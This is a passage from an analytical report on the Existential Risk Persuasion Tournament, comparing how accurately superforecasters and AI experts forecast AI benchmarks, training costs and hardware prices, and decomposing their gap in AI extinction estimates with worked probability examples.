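The Olympiad result surprised both groups most, as they had given it probabilities of only 2.3% and 8.6%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that their AI systems had solved five of the six problems, enough to reach the gold-medal standard. Neither system was an official contestant, but the institute counted the result.

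A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result in the most surprising tenth of their forecast about one time in ten. The superforecasters had three such results in four questions. If the questions were independent, the chance of three or more would be 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037, or about 1 in 270. The AI experts had one, on the Olympiad question, and the chance of at least one in four is 34%, so their record is compatible with good forecasts and some bad luck.

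Another forecasting experiment had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the statistician Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the superforecasters, recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind, missed by the most. In the second year, the machine learning researchers became better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The best-calibrated forecasts came from the Metaculus crowd and from Steinhardt himself. These results make it less likely that the tournament just happened to recruit superforecasters who were pessimistic about AI progress. But the experiment covered some of the same benchmarks in some of the same years as the tournament, so it is only partly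 independent evidence.

### How strongly the results favour the AI experts

Suppose Iris starts with even odds on which group understands AI progress better. The AI experts gave a 21.4% chance of a MATH score as high as the real one, 2.3 times the superforecasters' 9.3%. Her odds become 2.3 to 1 in the experts' favour, a probability of 70%. If she multiplies the ratios for all four questions, she gets 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65 to 1, and becomes 98.5% sure that the experts' forecasts were better.

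This is too high even if the four questions were unrelated. Iris knows the actual score, not just that it was at least some value, so she should compare how likely each group thought that score was. For Eva and Finn, the invented forecasters whose medians were five points apart, a score above 80 was 2.9 times as likely on Eva's forecast as on Finn's, but at exactly 80 her bell curve is only 2.4 times as high as his.

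The last column of the table makes this correction for the benchmarks, assuming that the two groups' forecasts were bell curves of equal width. The Olympiad ratio stays the same because the table treats the Olympiad question as a yes-or-no event.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio of chances | Ratio of curve heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
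| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| All four multiplied | – | – | 65 | 21 |

A bigger problem is that the four results are not independent evidence. Language models improved much faster than expected after 2022, and the same general-purpose models did well on mathematics, academic questions and reading comprehension. The systems that reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad were language models too. Someone who had known about this surge in 2022 would have expected all four results.

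An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the experts gave the surge a 25% chance and the superforecasters 9%, and both groups thought each of the four results was 80% likely with a surge and 5% likely without one. The experts' chance for any one result is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 23.8%, and the superforecasters' is 11.8%, a ratio of two. Multiplying four such ratios gives about 17 to 1. But the chance that all four happen together depends almost entirely on the surge. It is 10.2% for the experts and 3.7% for the superforecasters, a ratio of only 2.8. The ratio can't go above 25 / 9, however many more benchmarks the models beat.

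The geometric mean of the four real ratios, the fourth root of 65, is also 2.8. That would be roughly the right weight if the four results were a single piece of evidence. The Olympiad may deserve some separate weight, because writing full proofs is a different skill from answering multiple-choice questions. If the three benchmarks count as one result, with their geometric mean of 2.6, and the Olympiad counts as another, the combined weight is 2.6 × 3.7, or about 10. A fair weight is probably between three and ten to one, which would take Iris from 50% to between 75% and 91%.

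The AI experts' side of these ratios may also come from very few people, as it did on the tournament's other technical questions.

Iris's odds are about forecasts of AI progress. Even if she applied them in full to extinction, her estimate wouldn't change much. At even odds, a mixture of the two groups' forecasts gives (0.38% + 3%) / 2 = 1.7%. At three to one in the AI experts' favour it gives 2.3%, and at ten to one 2.8%. The benchmark results can't raise her estimate above the AI experts' 3%, and at even odds it would already be more than half that.

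### Spending, hardware prices and training efficiency

The tournament also had 2024 questions on the inputs to AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute lists "other AI progress indicators" among the resolved questions, but its September 2025 summary gives probabilities only for the benchmarks and the Olympiad. The input forecasts therefore have to be checked against outside estimates, which are less certain than test scores because companies rarely publish what they spend on training.

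The clearest miss was the forecast of spending on the largest training run. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar reports Epoch's estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022. If that is right, an existing model had already exceeded the 2024 forecast while the tournament was still running. Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch, had a lower estimate of $43 million, also above the forecast. In October 2022, however, GPT-4 was not yet public, and it was unclear how much OpenAI was spending on it.

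The experts' forecast of $60 million was closer but probably also too low. Epoch put the largest run of 2023 at about $61 million by adjusting its GPT-4 estimate for growth, which would mean that spending reached the experts' 2024 figure a year early. Starting from Cottier's $43 million in 2022, two years of growth at the low and high ends of Epoch's range, 34% and 91% a year, gives $77 million and $158 million. Cottier also found that the cost of final training runs grew about threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) between 2009 and 2022, and two years at that rate gives roughly $410 million. These extrapolations vary by a factor of five, but even the lowest is more than twice the superforecasters' median.

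The superforecasters may have erred mostly by starting from too low a cost. One team put the 2022 cost at $10 million, and growth from there to $35 million in 2024 would be about 87% a year, near the top of Epoch's range. If the median superforecaster started from a similar figure, the short-run growth they expected was reasonable, but they applied it to a number several times too small. A low starting point would not explain the forecasts of slow growth from 2024 to 2050.

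Hadshar notes that the resolution criteria included models that companies had trained but never released, a detail participants may also have overlooked. Cotra, whose forecasting model Hadshar compared with the tournament, thought the largest unreleased training runs might be two to eight times as expensive as the published ones. The tournament's forecasters did not raise this possibility in their written arguments.

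For hardware, participants forecast the lowest price of one GFLOPS, the capacity to do a billion arithmetic operations a second. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was nine cents. If a chip runs continuously for two years, one GFLOPS does about 6.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, so nine cents per GFLOPS is equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. Epoch's estimate for the best chips available in 2023 was 4.2 × 10¹⁸, six times the median forecast and already outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024.

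The sixfold gap may slightly overstate the mistake, because the question used a chip's retail price at release, and large companies pay a third to a half of that for computing power. But Cotra's 2022 forecast for 2025, 3.8 × 10¹⁸, allowed for such discounts, and Epoch's 2023 estimate had already exceeded it too.

Training efficiency is the hardest of the three to check because OpenAI's public tally, the natural source, had stopped receiving entries. Epoch's December 2022 analysis estimated from past data that the computation needed for training was halving every 0.75 years. Over six years, that rate would increase efficiency 256-fold, compared with about 13-fold at the superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years. Epoch's estimate describes a past trend, so it can't show that the superforecasters were wrong.

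Efficiency was also the only input on which the superforecasters predicted faster progress than Cotra, who expected the compute needed for a given level of performance to halve only every 2 to 3.5 years. Part of the difference is that Cotra was forecasting efficiency gains for a system that could transform the economy. She expected these to be slower than gains on a narrow task such as image classification, which researchers can work on directly.

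### Whether cautious forecasts were bound to fail first

The superforecasters' poor results may partly reflect when the forecasts were scored. A forecast that a milestone is decades away can be proved wrong as early as the next year, while a forecast that it will arrive by 2035 can't be proved wrong until 2036. Scoring in 2025 would therefore include the errors of forecasters who expected slow progress but leave out many errors of those who expected fast progress.

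This bias can be very large. Suppose Lena and Jonas each forecast 20 unrelated milestones. Lena gives each one a 2% chance of happening in any given year, and Jonas gives each one 10%. The true chance is 5%. After three years, about three milestones have happened, one a year. Each was five times as likely on Jonas's forecast as on Lena's, so a review of only these three favours Jonas by 5³ = 125 to 1.

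A fair review would also count the milestones that didn't happen. There were 20 chances for a milestone in the first year, 19 in the second and 18 in the third, and 54 of the 57 passed without one. Each of these non-events was 0.98 / 0.90 = 1.09 times as likely under Lena's forecast as under the other, which multiplies to about 99 to 1 in her favour over 54 cases. The overall ratio is 125 / 99, or about 1.3 to 1 against her, so the two forecasts are almost level.

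This objection applies to the Olympiad question, which was scored in 2025 only because an AI reached gold standard that year. Otherwise, the question would have stayed open. The question on the date of advanced AI is still open because no AI has met its criteria, so the AI experts' earlier dates could not yet have lowered their scores.

The benchmark questions are different because they had fixed deadlines. The institute would have scored them even if AI systems had done badly, and the experts would then have looked too bold. Without the Olympiad, the AI experts gave the results an average chance of 30%, and the superforecasters gave them 12.2%. Leaving it out lowers the typical ratio between the two groups' forecasts only from 2.8 to 2.6. The objection therefore removes some, but not most, of the evidence against the superforecasters.

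Many forecasts of rapid progress also failed to come true on time. On the Metaculus MATH question, the middle half of users' forecasts for 2023 ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, and the result was slightly lower, at 69.6%. In 2020, Cotra thought a training run costing at least $20 million was quite likely by the end of that year, and one costing $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-3, the best-known run of 2020, cost $4.6 million, although her forecast included unpublished runs. Her forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025 was more than ten times Epoch's 2023 estimate for the largest run up to then, though she had become less confident in it in 2022. Outside AI, both groups in the tournament expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters.

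Later AI forecasts have erred in both directions. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for the year were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and on RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research (1.1 against 1.13). They were too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%), and on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% against 72.6%). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair (88% against 80.9%). These year-ahead forecasts were evidently not always too cautious, so the 2022 misses were not an inevitable result of forecasting AI benchmarks.

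### Where the 2030 questions stand

The benchmark questions for 2030 are unlikely to show much more difference in accuracy between superforecasters and AI experts, because the two groups made similar forecasts and scores are already near the maximum. On Metaculus, the median forecast for the best score on QuALITY's hardest questions by January 2030 is 96.7%, though only 11 people have answered. If the best score is that high, superforecasters and AI experts who expected a lower one will be wrong by similar margins.

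The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2030 was about $100 million. If spending grew by only 34% a year from Cottier's estimate of $43 million for GPT-4, it would pass that level in mid-2025. The 2030 forecast therefore looks as inaccurate as the 2024 one, and scoring it will mostly count the same mistake twice.

To count as advanced AI in the tournament, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields of knowledge, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Hadshar judges this standard harder than a Metaculus question on "weak" AGI and easier than another on "strong" AGI, so the two questions are a useful bracket for it. When the tournament closed in October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for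 strong AGI. In July 2026, Metaculus listed them as August 2028 and October 2032.

The weak version was still open in July 2026, so nobody had yet publicly met the tournament's harder standard. But the bracket now runs from 2028 to 2032, well before the median forecasts of both the AI experts (2046) and the superforecasters (2060). It also ends before the superforecasters' 90% range starts in 2035, while the experts' range starts in 2029. The superforecasters gave less than a 5% chance of advanced AI arriving by 2030, and the experts gave about 7.6%, assuming a straight line between their 5th and 50th percentiles. If it does arrive in 2030, neither group's forecast would look good, though the experts' would again look somewhat better.

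A system might also be able to pass the four tests before anyone checks. The question requires that someone has trained and tested the system and that the public knows about it. Companies have little commercial reason to run a two-hour Turing test or to teach their best model a 1984 video game. If the question is still open at the end of 2030, that could reflect a lack of testing as much as a lack of ability.

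Whether Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 depends on his judgement and on whether he announces it. In July 2026, Metaculus' median forecast for the arrival of strong AGI was October 2032, less than two years after the deadline. A median that close usually goes with a substantial chance of arrival before the deadline. The superforecasters' 1% forecast now looks low, although Bostrom could apply a stricter or looser standard than Metaculus.

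If Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, that would be strong evidence for the AI experts' forecast of 9% over the superforecasters' 1%, because the experts' forecast made it nine times as likely. If he doesn't, that would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' forecast, which made this result 0.99 / 0.91 = 1.09 times as likely as the experts' did.

The Forecasting Research Institute will also score forecasts of three measures of AI's economic effects in 2030: American spending on computer research and development, the share of American output that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. Technical progress could exceed every forecast while these measures barely changed. The economic measures are more directly relevant than test scores to the disagreement over transformative AI.

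## Whether accurate forecasters gave higher or lower extinction estimates

The AI experts' lead on four AI questions is weak evidence about extinction, because it compares two groups on a single subject. A more direct check is whether participants who forecast well in general gave higher or lower extinction estimates than those who forecast badly. The experts' 3% would be more credible if the most accurate participants in both groups were mostly worried, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would be if they were mostly unworried. The 38 resolved questions made this check possible for the first time.

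### Accuracy on all 38 questions

The questions came in different units, such as dollars per kilogram of hydrogen, tonnes of captured carbon dioxide and percentages on an exam, so averaging the raw errors would be meaningless. The usual remedy is to calculate how many standard deviations each person's penalty for inaccuracy is from the average. If the average penalty on a question is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.10, someone with a penalty of 0.05 did 1.5 standard deviations better than average. These standardised scores have no units, so an analyst can average them across questions.

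According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On a bell curve, that is the distance from the median to the 57th percentile. Superforecasters had almost the same accuracy as experts answering questions in their own field.

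The institute also gave the questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. That gap is ten times the largest gap between groups in the tournament. The questions could therefore separate good forecasters from poor ones, so noisy scores alone don't explain the near-tie between superforecasters and experts.

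Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly, so its good overall record suggests that few of the 38 questions involved rapid change.

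The medians of the participants' forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

A median removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose 100 forecasters predict a test score that turns out to be 80. If their guesses scatter widely around 78, most miss by more than two points, but the median misses by about two. If their guesses scatter around 60, the median misses by 20, and adding more forecasters doesn't help. The misses on AI progress look like the second case, because most people erred in the same direction. Taking the median of 88 extinction estimates likewise doesn't correct a mistake that most of the 88 forecasters share.

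### Why the AI experts' lead vanishes in the total

The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes the overall result as "performance parity". The experts could still have had a clear lead on the AI questions. If the AI experts had been one standard deviation better on the four AI questions and no better on the other 34, their average lead would have been 4/38 = 0.11 standard deviations. With seven AI questions, to allow for some on spending and computing power, it would have been 0.18.

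The experts also lost ground on climate technology, where they were further off on carbon capture as well as hydrogen:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

On carbon capture, the experts' forecast was 60 times the actual figure and the superforecasters' was 32 times.

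In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot of it, and the AI experts happened to work on one that advanced quickly. If so, their greater accuracy on the AI questions is weaker evidence of insight than it seems. But the AI experts also underestimated progress, which is odd if they were biased towards optimism. The climate comparison is also weak, since it covers only two technologies and the tournament had only about nine climate experts.

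### Accuracy and risk estimates, person by person

To test whether accuracy was related to views on long-run risk, the Forecasting Research Institute ranked participants by their scores on the resolved questions and divided them into four equal groups. It compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100 and calculated the correlation between accuracy and each estimate. All the correlations were close to zero, meaning that more accurate participants did not tend to give much higher or lower estimates, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy is so far only limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

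This result is less surprising given that the superforecasters and the AI experts were almost equally accurate overall, though their extinction estimates differed eightfold. The difference between the groups therefore could not create much of a correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates. A strong correlation would have had to come from differences within each group.

With 169 people and no true relationship, the standard error of a correlation is about 1/√168 = 0.08, so an observed correlation has to exceed about 0.15 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. A true correlation of about 0.21 would have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. If the true correlation were 0.1, the test would miss it three times in four.

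Correlations of this size can correspond to large differences in the estimates. If individual extinction estimates have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, which is plausible given how widely the answers varied, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that the most accurate quarter of participants typically gave estimates 2.4 times as high as the least accurate quarter. An observed correlation of zero is consistent with a difference of that size in either direction. But the test makes it unlikely that accuracy accounts for a difference as large as the eightfold gap.

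These figures assume that the scores measure forecasting skill perfectly. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and some people's scores depend on far fewer because participants didn't have to answer every question. If half of the variation in scores was luck, the observed correlation with risk estimates would be √0.5 ≈ 0.71 times the true correlation between skill and risk estimates. The true correlation would then have to be 0.30, not 0.21, for the same 80% chance of detection.

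A relationship specific to AI would be even harder to detect. Suppose extinction estimates had a correlation of 0.4 with accuracy on the four AI questions and none with accuracy on the other 34. If everyone answered every question and scores on different questions were unrelated, the correlation with overall accuracy would be 0.4 × √(4/38) = 0.13, which the test would detect about 40% of the time. But people who did well on one AI question probably did well on the others too. If the AI scores had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the correlation with overall accuracy would be 0.19, and the test would detect it about 70% of the time.

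Nobody appears to have published a comparison of forecasters' accuracy on the AI questions alone with their estimates of AI extinction. FRI has released the tournament's anonymised data and code, so other researchers could attempt it. Pooling all the participants would be a mistake, because the AI experts were both more accurate on AI and more worried. The pooled data would probably show a positive correlation that reflected only the difference between the groups.

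The more informative test would compare forecasters within each group. Because the four AI results were so closely related, a superforecaster's score on them mostly reflects whether that person anticipated the surge in language models. Correlating these scores with extinction estimates among superforecasters would test the capability-belief hypothesis almost directly. With 88 superforecasters, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.3. With the 29 AI experts, the true correlation would have to be about 0.5 for the same chance of detection.

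Also, skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to rare events. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, says that most evidence about good forecasting comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%. It is hard to learn from rare events which forecaster is right. Suppose Priya gives a 3% chance to each of a long list of unrelated disasters, and Tom gives each 0.38%. Each time a disaster doesn't happen, that outcome was 0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.027 times as likely on Tom's forecast as on Priya's. It would take 87 such non-events in a row to favour Tom by ten to one, and only 38 of the tournament's questions, on all subjects, have resolved. Karger, Tetlock and a third colleague anticipated this difficulty before the tournament, in a 2022 proposal that described existential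 risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

Some accurate forecasters outside the tournament gave higher estimates of AI risk than its average superforecaster. One reader noted that this was true of Samotsvety and Metaculus, both of which Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, had singled out for strong results in his annual contests. Hadshar lists a Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for AI extinction by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The Metaculus crowd was also among the best calibrated in Steinhardt's benchmark study. The reader admitted that Alexander's picks were a tiny sample chosen by one writer. They still show that forecasters with good records don't all give estimates as low as the superforecasters' median.

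### People who were good at predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scores measure how well each participant predicted the two groups' medians. Hadshar reports that among both superforecasters and experts, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The table compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group on AI risk.

| Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
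|---|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (29–30) | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The top AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was about a twelfth of the median for all AI experts, and lower than the median for all superforecasters. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters shrinks from eightfold to 2.7-fold when only the top fifth of each group is compared. However, the figures for the top AI experts come from five people, so one or two different answers could have changed them a lot.

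If predicting other people well is a sign of good judgement, these results favour the lower estimates. Hadshar notes some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but cautions that nobody knows whether this extends to forecasts decades ahead. She also points out that although the superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than the experts overall, the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, and the superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters. They may simply have known their colleagues' opinions, since they are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

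This caveat explains why superforecasters outscored experts, but not why the less worried people within each group did better. People may assume that others think as they do. Suppose Marta thinks AI extinction is 20% likely, and predicts medians of 2% for the superforecasters and 8% for the AI experts. Omar thinks it is 0.5% likely, and predicts 0.5% and 2%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so Omar gets the better score on both predictions. Most participants gave low estimates, so people who assumed that others agreed with them scored better if their own estimates were low. Omar's score shows that he was closer to the typical opinion, which could still be wrong.

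The tournament's data fit this explanation. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. That mistake alone would lower their reciprocal scores. The link between low reciprocal scores and high risk estimates may therefore be largely the same finding, and treating both as evidence against the proponents' estimates would be double counting.

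The reciprocal-scoring result is also compatible with the near-zero correlations between real accuracy and risk estimates. If reciprocal scores had a correlation of 0.3 with short-run accuracy and −0.3 with risk estimates, and nothing else connected accuracy to risk estimates, the correlation between accuracy and risk estimates would be 0.3 × −0.3 = −0.09. A test with 169 people would detect a correlation of that size only about one time in five.

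### Extreme forecasts at long range

Karger and colleagues found in their 2025 paper that strong proponents of AI risk were extreme only in their long-range forecasts. The gap between the group medians, measured in percentage points, also grew with the forecast horizon. The AI experts' median estimate of AI extinction exceeded the superforecasters' by only 0.02 points for 2030, 1.1 for 2050 and 2.6 for 2100.

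The pattern reverses when the estimates are compared as ratios. The AI experts' estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. The 2030 ratio deserves little weight because it depends on the superforecasters' median of one in a million, which few people can distinguish from one in a hundred thousand. Also, the paper compares strong proponents of AI risk with everyone else, and not all AI experts were strong proponents. Even so, the claim that the proponents' short-range forecasts were unremarkable is safer for ordinary forecasts than for very small probabilities of disaster.

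Karger and colleagues use the pattern to explain why four months of discussion changed so few minds. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners who updated correctly on each new argument. It is less puzzling if people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially when nobody would check their answers for decades. A forecast for 2024 can embarrass the forecaster within two years, but a forecast for 2100 can't, so loyalty to a cause or a community has more room to influence it.

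People without any such bias could produce the same pattern. Someone who believes that AI will be fairly harmless until it exceeds human abilities, and very dangerous afterwards, would give low probabilities of disaster for 2030 and high ones for 2100. The fear of embarrassment also applies to sceptics. A superforecaster who gave a tiny probability for 2100 was equally safe from correction, and the superforecasters' median did not move much either.

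Ideal reasoners can also hear the same argument and stay equally far apart. Suppose an argument about self-improving AI persuades everybody to double their odds of extinction. A person at 0.38% moves to 0.76%, and a person at 3% moves to 5.8%. Both have taken the argument seriously, but their estimates still differ by a factor of almost eight. The estimates would converge only if the two people disagreed about the strength of the arguments in a way that happened to close the gap, or if they treated each other's opinions as evidence. Treating opinions as evidence is reasonable only for someone who trusts the other side's judgement. Experts could doubt that superforecasters, as generalists, understood AI, and superforecasters could doubt that a self-selected group of experts was impartial.

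### Other explanations for the lack of agreement

Another possible explanation is that participants were tired. One participant recalled that the superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, when the organisers had dropped the first team stage's requirement to post. McCluskey thought that most of the useful persuasion happened within a couple of weeks, though the phase lasted nearly three months. Many experts had also left. *Deep Analysis*, the language model's unverified comparison of the two versions of the tournament paper, gives the number who finished as 72 superforecasters and 39 experts, which matches the dropout rates of 19% and 51%. If those numbers are right, the superforecasters outnumbered the experts by nearly two to one at the end.

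Karger doubts that more effort would have helped. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he cites a smaller, later FRI project in which sceptics and worried forecasters spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and still barely converged. He thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end, and sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. This is good evidence that the camps didn't disagree merely because they had talked too little, but it is weaker evidence about the tournament itself, where people had dozens of other questions to answer and some never joined the discussion.

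Public commitment could also have made people stubborn, since it is harder to abandon a position in front of colleagues. *Deep Analysis* quotes the journal version of the paper as raising this worry and suggesting that a future tournament keep judgements anonymous throughout. If the quotation is accurate, the organisers themselves suspect this flaw in their design. But at least one team consisted mostly of people with anonymous usernames, so it may already have had much of this protection.

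McCluskey himself puts more weight on beliefs about AI. He said many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that had led to past disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a man who found it mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable. This suggests that discussion could work when it addressed a specific obstacle, but each person may have had several, most of which never came up.

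Karger also suggests that the two camps may have different general views of the world. Tournament participants who gave higher estimates for one risk tended to give higher estimates for others. He thinks this could reflect beliefs about how fragile the world is, or how well governments respond to threats, that have little to do with AI.

The size of the gap on other risks supports him. The groups' estimates differed by almost as large a ratio for nuclear war as for AI, and beliefs about the pace of AI progress can't explain the disagreement about nuclear war. According to a reader of the full report, the nuclear experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI is 7.9. For extinction from any cause, Karger puts the experts at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%, a ratio of six.

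However, the nuclear experts and the AI experts were different people, and specialists may choose a field because they already find it alarming. That would produce similar ratios for both subjects without any shared outlook. The correlation between one person's estimates of different risks is better evidence for a shared outlook, though it could also come from a habit of giving large or small numbers for every unlikely disaster.

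## How much of the extinction gap comes from beliefs about when advanced AI arrives

The postmortem survey has the forecasts needed to split each group's extinction estimate into the chance that advanced AI arrives and the chance of extinction if it does. Participants estimated the chance of AGI and of TAI by 2070, and the chance of human extinction assuming one or the other had arrived by then.

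### What the survey found

The table shows medians for the 78 superforecasters and the 21 to 23 AI experts who answered. The last row shows their earlier forecasts from the tournament.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.75% | 15% | 4.0 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
| Extinction by 2100, if TAI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3.0 |
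| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2200, if TAI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |
| AI extinction by 2100, tournament forecast | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |

The tournament forecasts in the last row are lower than the 0.38% and 3% for the full groups because the row excludes participants who skipped the survey. Excluding them lowers the superforecasters' median by two-fifths, so these medians are sensitive to who answered.

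Beliefs about when AGI arrives don't explain the whole gap, because the groups still disagree about extinction when both assume that AGI has arrived. The ratio between their forecasts falls from 8.9 to 6 when they assume AGI and to 3 when they assume TAI. Measured in orders of magnitude, the gap falls from 0.95 to 0.78 and 0.48, so assuming AGI removes about 18% of it and assuming TAI removes half.

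The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled under either assumption, from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts' estimate tripled with AGI and rose by half with TAI. A superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would therefore typically estimate 1%, still half of what the AI experts estimated without either assumption.

### Splitting the gap into two factors

Multiplying the survey medians for AGI gives each group's implied extinction risk:

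Superforecasters: 13% × 1% = 0.13%

AI experts: 20% × 6% = 1.2%

The experts' extinction forecast is 9.2 times the superforecasters'. This is the product of a 1.5-fold difference in their probabilities that AGI arrives (20 / 13 = 1.54) and a 6-fold difference in their probabilities of extinction if it does.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so we can calculate each factor's share of the gap. The base-ten logarithm of 1.54 is 0.19 and that of 6 is 0.78, for a total of 0.97. Beliefs about AGI's arrival account for about 19% of the gap, and beliefs about extinction once AGI exists account for the other 81%.

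Measured in percentage points, the share of the gap that comes from arrival forecasts depends on the order of the steps. If the superforecasters first adopt the experts' 20% chance that advanced AI arrives, their extinction risk rises from 0.13% to 0.2%, which covers 7% of the gap to the experts' 1.2%. If they first adopt the experts' 6% chance of extinction if it arrives, their risk rises to 0.78%, and adopting the arrival forecast then covers the remaining 39% of the gap. On a log scale, the arrival share is 19% in either order.

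The result for TAI is very different:

Superforecasters: 3.75% × 1% = 0.0375%

AI experts: 15% × 3% = 0.45%

The ratio is now 12, the product of a 4-fold difference in beliefs about arrival and a 3-fold difference in beliefs about extinction. The base-10 logarithms of 4 and 3 are 0.60 and 0.48, so beliefs about arrival account for 56% of the gap on a log scale.

### Why the answer depends on the definition

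In the survey, AGI meant cheap AI that replaces human labour or transforms the world as much as that would, while TAI meant economic growth of over 15% in a year. Growth that fast would be hard to explain without something like AGI, so the chance of TAI can be treated as the chance of AGI multiplied by the chance that AGI leads to such growth.

For the superforecasters, the chance of explosive growth given AGI is 3.75 / 13 = 29%. For the AI experts it is 15 / 20 = 75%. Adding this step splits the 12-fold TAI gap into three parts:

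| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Output then grows by over 15% in a year | 29% | 75% | 2.6 | 38% |
| Extinction by 2100 after such growth | 1% | 3% | 3.0 | 44% |

The arrival of AGI contributes 17% here and 19% in the simpler calculation, so the two definitions give similar results for it. The rest of the 56% comes from disagreement about what AGI would do to the economy. An AI expert and a superforecaster could agree on the year when machines will be able to do every job, but disagree about whether output would then soar or be held back by regulation, construction and energy supply.

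Some of that 38% could still reflect beliefs about how capable AGI will be. Someone who pictures AGI quickly becoming far cleverer than any human would expect more growth than someone who pictures a cheap substitute for an ordinary office worker. The survey had no question about how capable participants imagined AGI to be.

The share of the extinction gap that comes from beliefs about arrival rises as the definition of arrival becomes more demanding. If "arrival" meant an AI that is able to kill everyone and is trying to, both groups would probably give a high chance of extinction after that, and nearly all of their disagreement would be about arrival. If it meant an AI that can write a passable school essay, both groups would say arrival was certain, and none of the gap would come from it. AGI and TAI lie between these extremes, and there is no uniquely correct definition to use when dividing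 the estimate.

The AI experts gave a 6% chance of extinction after AGI but only 3% after TAI, although TAI is the more dramatic event. They may have reasoned that a world whose output is growing by 15% a year still has a working economy, so its AI is probably under some control. The difference could also be noise, since there were only 23 respondents. If they had answered 6% to both questions, the arrival share for TAI would have been 44% instead of 56%.

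### How stable the arrival forecasts are

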